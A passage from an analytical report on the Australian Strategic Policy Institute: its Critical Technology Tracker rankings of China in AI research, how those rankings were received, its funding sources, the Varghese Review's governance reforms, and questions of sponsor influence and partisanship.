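The breadth of the categories probably matters as much. ASPI's definition of machine learning includes facial recognition and content recommendation, and its definition of advanced data analytics extends to insurance and climate monitoring. A country could dominate both without training a large language model. The United States led natural language processing, the category closest to chatbots, until March 2026, so the research ranking matched the ranking of models for most of the period in which today's models were developed. This explanation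 fits generative AI less well, because that category directly covers systems that produce text, images and code, and China's lead in it already had a high rating in December 2025. But the definition also includes uses of such systems in education and science, and many papers on those uses would contain little about how to build a better model.

The remaining possibility is that products lag behind research, in which case Chinese models should catch up as the research matures. The best precedent is electric batteries. China's battery research grew quickly from the early 2000s, and by 2022 the country made 77 per cent of the world's supply. Research was not the only cause, because China had also spent a reported US$29 billion on subsidies and tax incentives for electric vehicles. Research can also benefit production long afterwards, as it has with chips. Taiwan fell from third in chip research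 in 2003–2007 to seventh in 2019–2023, but made 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

A country that leads in research on a technology may not go on to make the best products. According to ASPI, China produced around 75 per cent of the high-impact research on aircraft engines in 2025, but the 2024 report treats its lead as an effort to catch up with countries that already make better engines. A country may publish heavily on a technology because it is behind. These cases are weak evidence about AI, where products can follow research within months, and a delay between research and products is the explanation with the least direct evidence.

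ASPI's writers have argued that the Tracker can still give early warning. After DeepSeek's release, The Strategist (2025) pointed to China's growing share of research on machine learning and natural language processing and said that the news should not have been a complete shock. Gaida and colleagues made a similar argument about China's 2021 hypersonic missile test, which reportedly surprised American intelligence. Their evidence was China's share of aircraft-engine research in 2018–2022, which includes papers published after the test. Both arguments were made after the event, and a forecast would be a better test of the Tracker.

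### Reception and use

*China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2025), a *Nature* news article, reported the December 2025 results accurately and helped them reach a wide audience. But TechRadar's headline turned a lead in 89 per cent of the technologies into a lead in "up to 89% of tech research", which could easily suggest that China does nearly nine-tenths of the research. In the fields China led, its share of high-impact papers in 2019–2023 ranged from about a fifth, where the race was closest, to 73 per cent in hypersonic detection. Asia Times went further than TechRadar and wrote that China led the world in nearly 90 per cent of the technologies themselves, not just in research on them.

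The Chinese reaction that Asia Times described in December 2025 came from columnists and online commentators, not the government. Zhang Jingjuan, a columnist for the news site Guancha, called ASPI "a notorious anti-China think tank" and said it was exaggerating China's lead to push the United States, Britain and Australia into closer security cooperation with Japan and South Korea. Another commentator accused it of manufacturing a scare and attacked its funding. Both objected to ASPI's motives, but neither, as quoted, offered a different count or named a technology in which ASPI was wrong about China's lead.

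There is little evidence that the Tracker has changed government policy. ASPI (2025) tells prospective subscribers that government departments use it to assess strategic risk and research collaboration, but names no department or decision. Australia published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, the day after the Tracker's new results came out. Asia Times mentioned the two together, but the passages it quoted from the plan concern security risks and foreign investment and do not refer to the Tracker.

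ASPI's *Funding & Team* (2026) thanks the Australian defence department's science agency for material that helped with the Tracker's original searches, and IP Australia, the national patent office, for help with the planned patent data. It says IP Australia's help is not an endorsement of the findings.

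## Who funds ASPI and whether it is independent

The Australian government supplied about two-thirds of ASPI's revenue in the year to June 2025. ASPI's annual report gives the breakdown and names each sponsor.

| Source of revenue, 2024–25 | A$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defence, core funding | 4.00 | 28.0% |
| Federal agencies, including Defence project payments | 2.98 | 20.8% |
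| Department of Defence, Washington office | 2.50 | 17.5% |
| Overseas governments | 1.44 | 10.0% |
| Private companies not listed as defence firms | 1.11 | 7.8% |
| Civil society and universities | 0.67 | 4.7% |
| State, territory and local governments | 0.53 | 3.7% |
| Events | 0.49 | 3.4% |
| Defence industries | 0.40 | 2.8% |
| Interest, donations and currency gains | 0.20 | 1.4% |
| Total | 14.31 | 100% |

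Core funding pays for ASPI's general running, not for a named project. Defence also paid A$987,000 for specific jobs, mostly workshops for air force personnel, which brought its share of ASPI's revenue to 52 per cent in 2024–25. Defence supplied all of ASPI's funding in 2001 and 43 per cent in 2018–19. ASPI says its "diversified funding model" is essential to its independence, but by this measure it depended on Defence at least as much in 2024–25 as in 2018–19. Without the Washington grant, Defence's share in 2024–25 would have been about 42 per cent.

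Arms companies provide a small share of ASPI's funding, much less than its reputation might suggest. Thales gave A$150,000, Northrop Grumman about A$53,000 and QinetiQ A$50,000, while Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Navantia, DroneShield, IHI and SAPA gave between A$25,000 and A$40,000 each. ASPI lists the American defence contractor Leidos under "private sector", but including its A$50,000 raises the defence industry's share to 3.1 per cent. The main technology sponsors were Cisco (A$150,000), Amazon Web Services (A$100,000), Google (A$70,000) and Oracle (A$50,000).

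The US State Department was the largest overseas funder, giving A$792,000 for three projects. Most of that went to research on "persuasive technology". The European Commission gave A$416,000 for work on hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war. The Office of National Intelligence, which coordinates Australia's intelligence agencies, paid A$164,800 for the Critical Technology Tracker. Donations totalled A$1,050.

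### The American funding freeze

In early 2025 the Trump administration paused State Department grants, and ASPI suspended some of its research on China, according to Capital Brief's *ASPI suspends China research as Trump's cuts bite*. Saving Seafood (2025), a fishing industry news site, put the loss at about 1.2 million dollars, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, but did not specify whether these were Australian or American dollars.

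The Chinese government used the episode to criticise ASPI. In *Australian anti-China think tank decried*, Zhao (2025) reported for the state newspaper China Daily that an ASPI analyst had appealed online for the funding to resume. A foreign ministry spokeswoman called the appeal a self-exposure and accused ASPI of spreading lies about China.

The suspension is good evidence that some of the research depended on American money, but not that Washington dictated the results. ASPI's work on China continued. *The party's AI* came out that December, with a grant of A$151,103 from the Human Rights Foundation.

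### Who chooses the council and the director

The Minister for Defence appoints ASPI's council, and in 2022 the minister also had the decisive say over its director. Peter Dutton, defence minister in the Coalition government, announced on 29 March that Justin Bassi had been selected (Dutton 2022, *Appointment of a new Executive Director of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute*). The government lost office less than two months later. Bassi had been chief of staff to the foreign minister, Marise Payne, and before that national security adviser to Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull.

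Ravlic (2022) reported in *Jobs for the boys accusations hit federal Liberal Party* that the council preferred another shortlisted candidate to Bassi, according to documents The Guardian obtained under freedom of information law. The documents show that a minister could override the body responsible for protecting ASPI's independence. They do not suggest that Dutton imposed an unqualified director, since the briefing notes quoted in HR Career's *Dutton's pick uncovered* also rated Bassi as suitable.

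### The Varghese Review

In 2024 the government commissioned Peter Varghese, a former head of the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, to review about A$40 million a year in federal funding for research, events and training on national security. Varghese (2024) wrote in *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* that ASPI attracted more comments, good and bad, than any other institution. The written submissions about ASPI were very positive, though he suspected that ASPI had encouraged many of them. The views he heard in person were more mixed.

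Varghese credited ASPI with some ground-breaking work. A 2003 report on Solomon Islands anticipated the regional intervention there, and he called its research on Uyghurs "a textbook example" of how to use open sources. He mainly criticised "op-ed overreach" by Bassi's predecessor, Peter Jennings. Varghese wrote that too many of Jennings's opinion articles were based on personal views instead of ASPI research and turned into partisan commentary or personal attacks. He also blamed the council for failing to step in. ASPI had not had an external evaluation since 2007.

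He proposed a council of up to eight people. The minister would appoint the chair and two others, the Leader of the Opposition would appoint two, and the council could add three. The council, not the minister, would choose the director.

The Australian Government agreed in principle in December 2024 but changed some of the wording. Under its version, the minister, the Opposition leader and the council "nominate" members, and the government completes the appointments through its usual process for public boards. The council appoints the director "in consultation with" the minister. The government said ASPI's constitution already required this. If so, the requirement did not prevent the outcome of 2022. Bassi's term ends in April 2027, and the choice of a successor will be a better guide to the council's power than the wording.

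Capital Brief's *Labor wants permanent say on ASPI board appointments* emphasised that Labor would keep a say even out of office. The Coalition would too, and the Opposition already had one nominee. On paper, the plan would reduce a minister's influence over the council, because the minister would make three of the eight nominations, fewer than now.

Bassi saw the reforms as a threat. He said they showed "a clear pattern of bringing greater government control", according to *Foreign policy think tank ASPI in the firing line*, a news report that Opposition Senator Paterson reposted. Bassi objected especially to government observers on the boards of think tanks that receive operating grants. Varghese had argued that observers would take no part in decisions, and that most institutions that already had them found them useful. But the government called observer status appropriate "at a minimum",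 which gave Bassi's worry some basis. Ten months later, ASPI's annual report was much milder and described the review as validating the role of independent think tanks.

The government also accepted Varghese's advice to stop paying for ASPI's Washington office after June 2025. Defence had added A$5 million to ASPI's grant in 2021 to open the office. Varghese thought visiting Australian ministers could easily find American hosts for their speeches, and that only the government, mainly through its embassy, should try to influence American policy on Australia's behalf. ASPI could still keep an office there with private money.

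The Coalition called the changes payback for ASPI's criticism of China, according to *Labor accused of payback against ASPI think tank* (McIlroy and Connors, 2024). Jennings said in PS News (2025) that he had seen many attempts to muzzle ASPI over 20 years, almost all by the bureaucracy. Varghese rejected defunding ASPI for its views on China or its criticism of policy, and called shutting down a think tank over its opinions "dangerous". His objection to the Washington office would apply to any government-funded institute that lobbied abroad, whatever its politics. Still, the decision cost ASPI a grant that had provided 17.5 per cent of its revenue.

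### Competing for core funding

Varghese also recommended that think tanks compete for their operating grants every five years, because the existing system looked like favouritism. The Department of Defence announced the new scheme in September 2026 and valued it at A$59 million over five years (*Defence Strategic Policy Research Program grants now open*, 2026). The program's page, *Defence Strategic Policy Research Program*, lists A$58.3 million for grants from 2027–28 to 2031–32. Applications closed on 30 September.

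Commonwealth companies such as ASPI may apply, but the page lists no winners, and there was no public sign by early December that ASPI had won a grant. (The 15 awards in the Department of Defence's *2026 Strategic Policy Grants Program announcement* (2026) belong to a separate scheme for individual projects.)

The new program offers about A$11.7 million a year, and ASPI would need more than a third of that to replace its current core funding. The pool is roughly the size of the old one, which went to four recipients under operating agreements, so funding a newcomer would probably mean less money for an established institute. Applicants must also explain what they would do with only 75 or 50 per cent of the amount they request.

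Competition for grants should make favouritism harder, but the scheme gives the government more influence over what think tanks study. A recipient must direct most of its ordinary work to official research priorities, seen through a "Defence lens", and Defence must approve its project plan each year. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2026–27 government priorities for strategic policy research* set out the first list of these priorities in June 2026. The Minister for Defence decides who gets the grants, after advice from a committee.

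In *What are think tanks for?*, a podcast episode from late 2026, Lim asked whether a government can want think tanks to challenge its policies while directing more of their research. It can, if its priorities set the topics but not the conclusions. Even then, a defence program is unlikely to fund some of ASPI's AI work, such as its tests of political censorship in chatbots.

### Do sponsors shape the findings?

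One charge against ASPI is that its sponsors influence its conclusions. Its own accounts contain several cases that deserve a closer look.

Cisco, which sells network equipment, paid ASPI A$100,000 for a project on "high-risk" technology vendors in the Asia-Pacific. Governments often apply that label to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, one of Cisco's competitors. A recommendation to avoid those suppliers would help Cisco, whether or not it was good advice.

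Mitsubishi Heavy Industries gave A$25,000 towards ASPI's defence conference in June 2025, while competing with a German shipbuilder to supply Australia's new frigates. Days after the conference, The Strategist published an article whose headline warned that Germany's improving chances could harm relations with Japan. The timing looks awkward, but the sponsorship was for the conference, and a defence institute could hardly ignore such a large purchase.

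Google was a sponsor when ASPI began work on *The party's AI*, which compared Chinese models with Google's Gemini. But the study's best evidence, the change of host, does not depend on how Gemini performed.

None of this proves that a sponsor changed a finding. Varghese's assessment of ASPI describes no evidence that one did, such as a draft rewritten at a sponsor's request or an unwelcome result left unpublished. The sums are also small compared with total revenue, although an analyst whose project has only one sponsor may feel more pressure than one would expect from the institute-wide percentages.

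There is better evidence that funders influence which subjects ASPI studies. ASPI does research for Defence on "mutually agreed" projects, and the American funding freeze halted work that had no other funder at the time. The Office of National Intelligence also influences what ASPI measures by paying for the Tracker. It has little obvious way to change a country's citation count, but choosing the technologies and search terms involves more judgement.

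Sponsors can also gain publicity from their association with ASPI without influencing any research. QinetiQ shared two public panels with ASPI on carrying out the government's defence strategy, one of them at an air show.

ASPI defends its independence by saying that it has many funders and names them all. In ASPI's opening statement to a Senate committee in October 2025, Bassi said it was one of the only think tanks to publish an annual report disclosing every source of funding. This openness is valuable because outsiders could not otherwise examine cases like Cisco's, but disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Varghese wanted boards to consider how a funder's business interests relate to the subject of a report. He also found that free-standing think tanks had a more mixed record of managing outside money than university-based ones.

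### One line on China

Hugh White, ASPI's first director, has criticised it for taking a single hawkish line on China. So have Allan Behm, a former senior defence official, and the former Labor ministers Kim Carr and Bob Carr. Bassi told the Senate committee that ASPI "does not have institutional views".

ASPI's analysts disagree about how to respond to Chinese power, but their published work on AI shows much less dispute over whether that power is a threat. Varghese heard a related complaint about the whole sector from some people, who said they knew what position an organisation would take on an issue before they had read its research.

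ASPI's overseas government funders in 2024–25 were the United States and six of its allies or partners: Britain, Canada, Japan, India, the Netherlands and the European Commission. Their funding may be a result of ASPI's views rather than the cause of them. An institute that worries about China will tend to hire people with the same worry, and governments that share it will tend to commission their work.

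An ASPI report on Chinese censorship or espionage can be accurate but still give readers a one-sided picture if the institute rarely looks for evidence that would make China seem less threatening. The Tracker is less prone to this selection bias because it applies the same counting rule to every country.

Critics also say that ASPI's China research has wrongly harmed individuals. They cite an apology that ASPI made to a researcher in 2020, and 32 academics whom the press named in coverage of links with China. The apology is the stronger evidence, because ASPI itself accepted that it had something to put right. The press coverage is harder to assess. Being named can damage a career, but whether it was unfair depends on what each person had done, and newspapers share responsibility for how they use a think tank's research.

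ASPI usually defends itself by saying that its analysts write in their own names. That doesn't help much here, because the institute still publishes the work and lends it authority. The risk is greatest when readers apply findings about an institution to individuals. A Chinese university's close ties with the military may justify checking a joint project, but they don't show that a particular scientist who worked there did anything wrong.

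### Party politics

In 2025 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, accused ASPI of partisanship over its reports on the defence budget. The suspicion is understandable, because Bassi worked under Coalition ministers and Dutton selected him. Varghese's criticism of Jennings's articles shows that the suspicion predates Bassi. But Varghese also said that Bassi and the council's chair were working to correct the earlier overreach.

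In 2024–25, ASPI's council included former politicians from both Labor and the Coalition. Its chair was Gai Brodtmann, a former Labor member of parliament, and David Feeney, another former Labor politician, joined during the year. The other members included John Anderson and Michael Keenan, both former Coalition ministers. Feeney criticised the Labor government's response to the Varghese Review, so the argument over ASPI does not follow party lines exactly.

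ASPI has published its budget report, *The Cost of Defence*, since 2001, under both Coalition and Labor governments. Varghese noted that for many years the report was one of the few detailed analyses of defence spending outside government. According to Defence Connect's *Cash?*, the latest edition found that a record defence commitment had funding shortfalls and left too much of the spending until later years. Comparing how harshly ASPI judged Coalition and Labor budgets would test the charge of partisanship better than examining the backgrounds of its staff.

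The reports are good evidence that ministers do not control what ASPI publishes, because they criticise the government that owns and largely funds it. They are weaker evidence of independence from the Department of Defence or the arms industry, both of which would benefit from a larger defence budget. ASPI's *The cost of Defence 2025–2026* (2025) thanks SAPA, one of ASPI's defence industry sponsors, for supporting the project. The company gave A$20,000.
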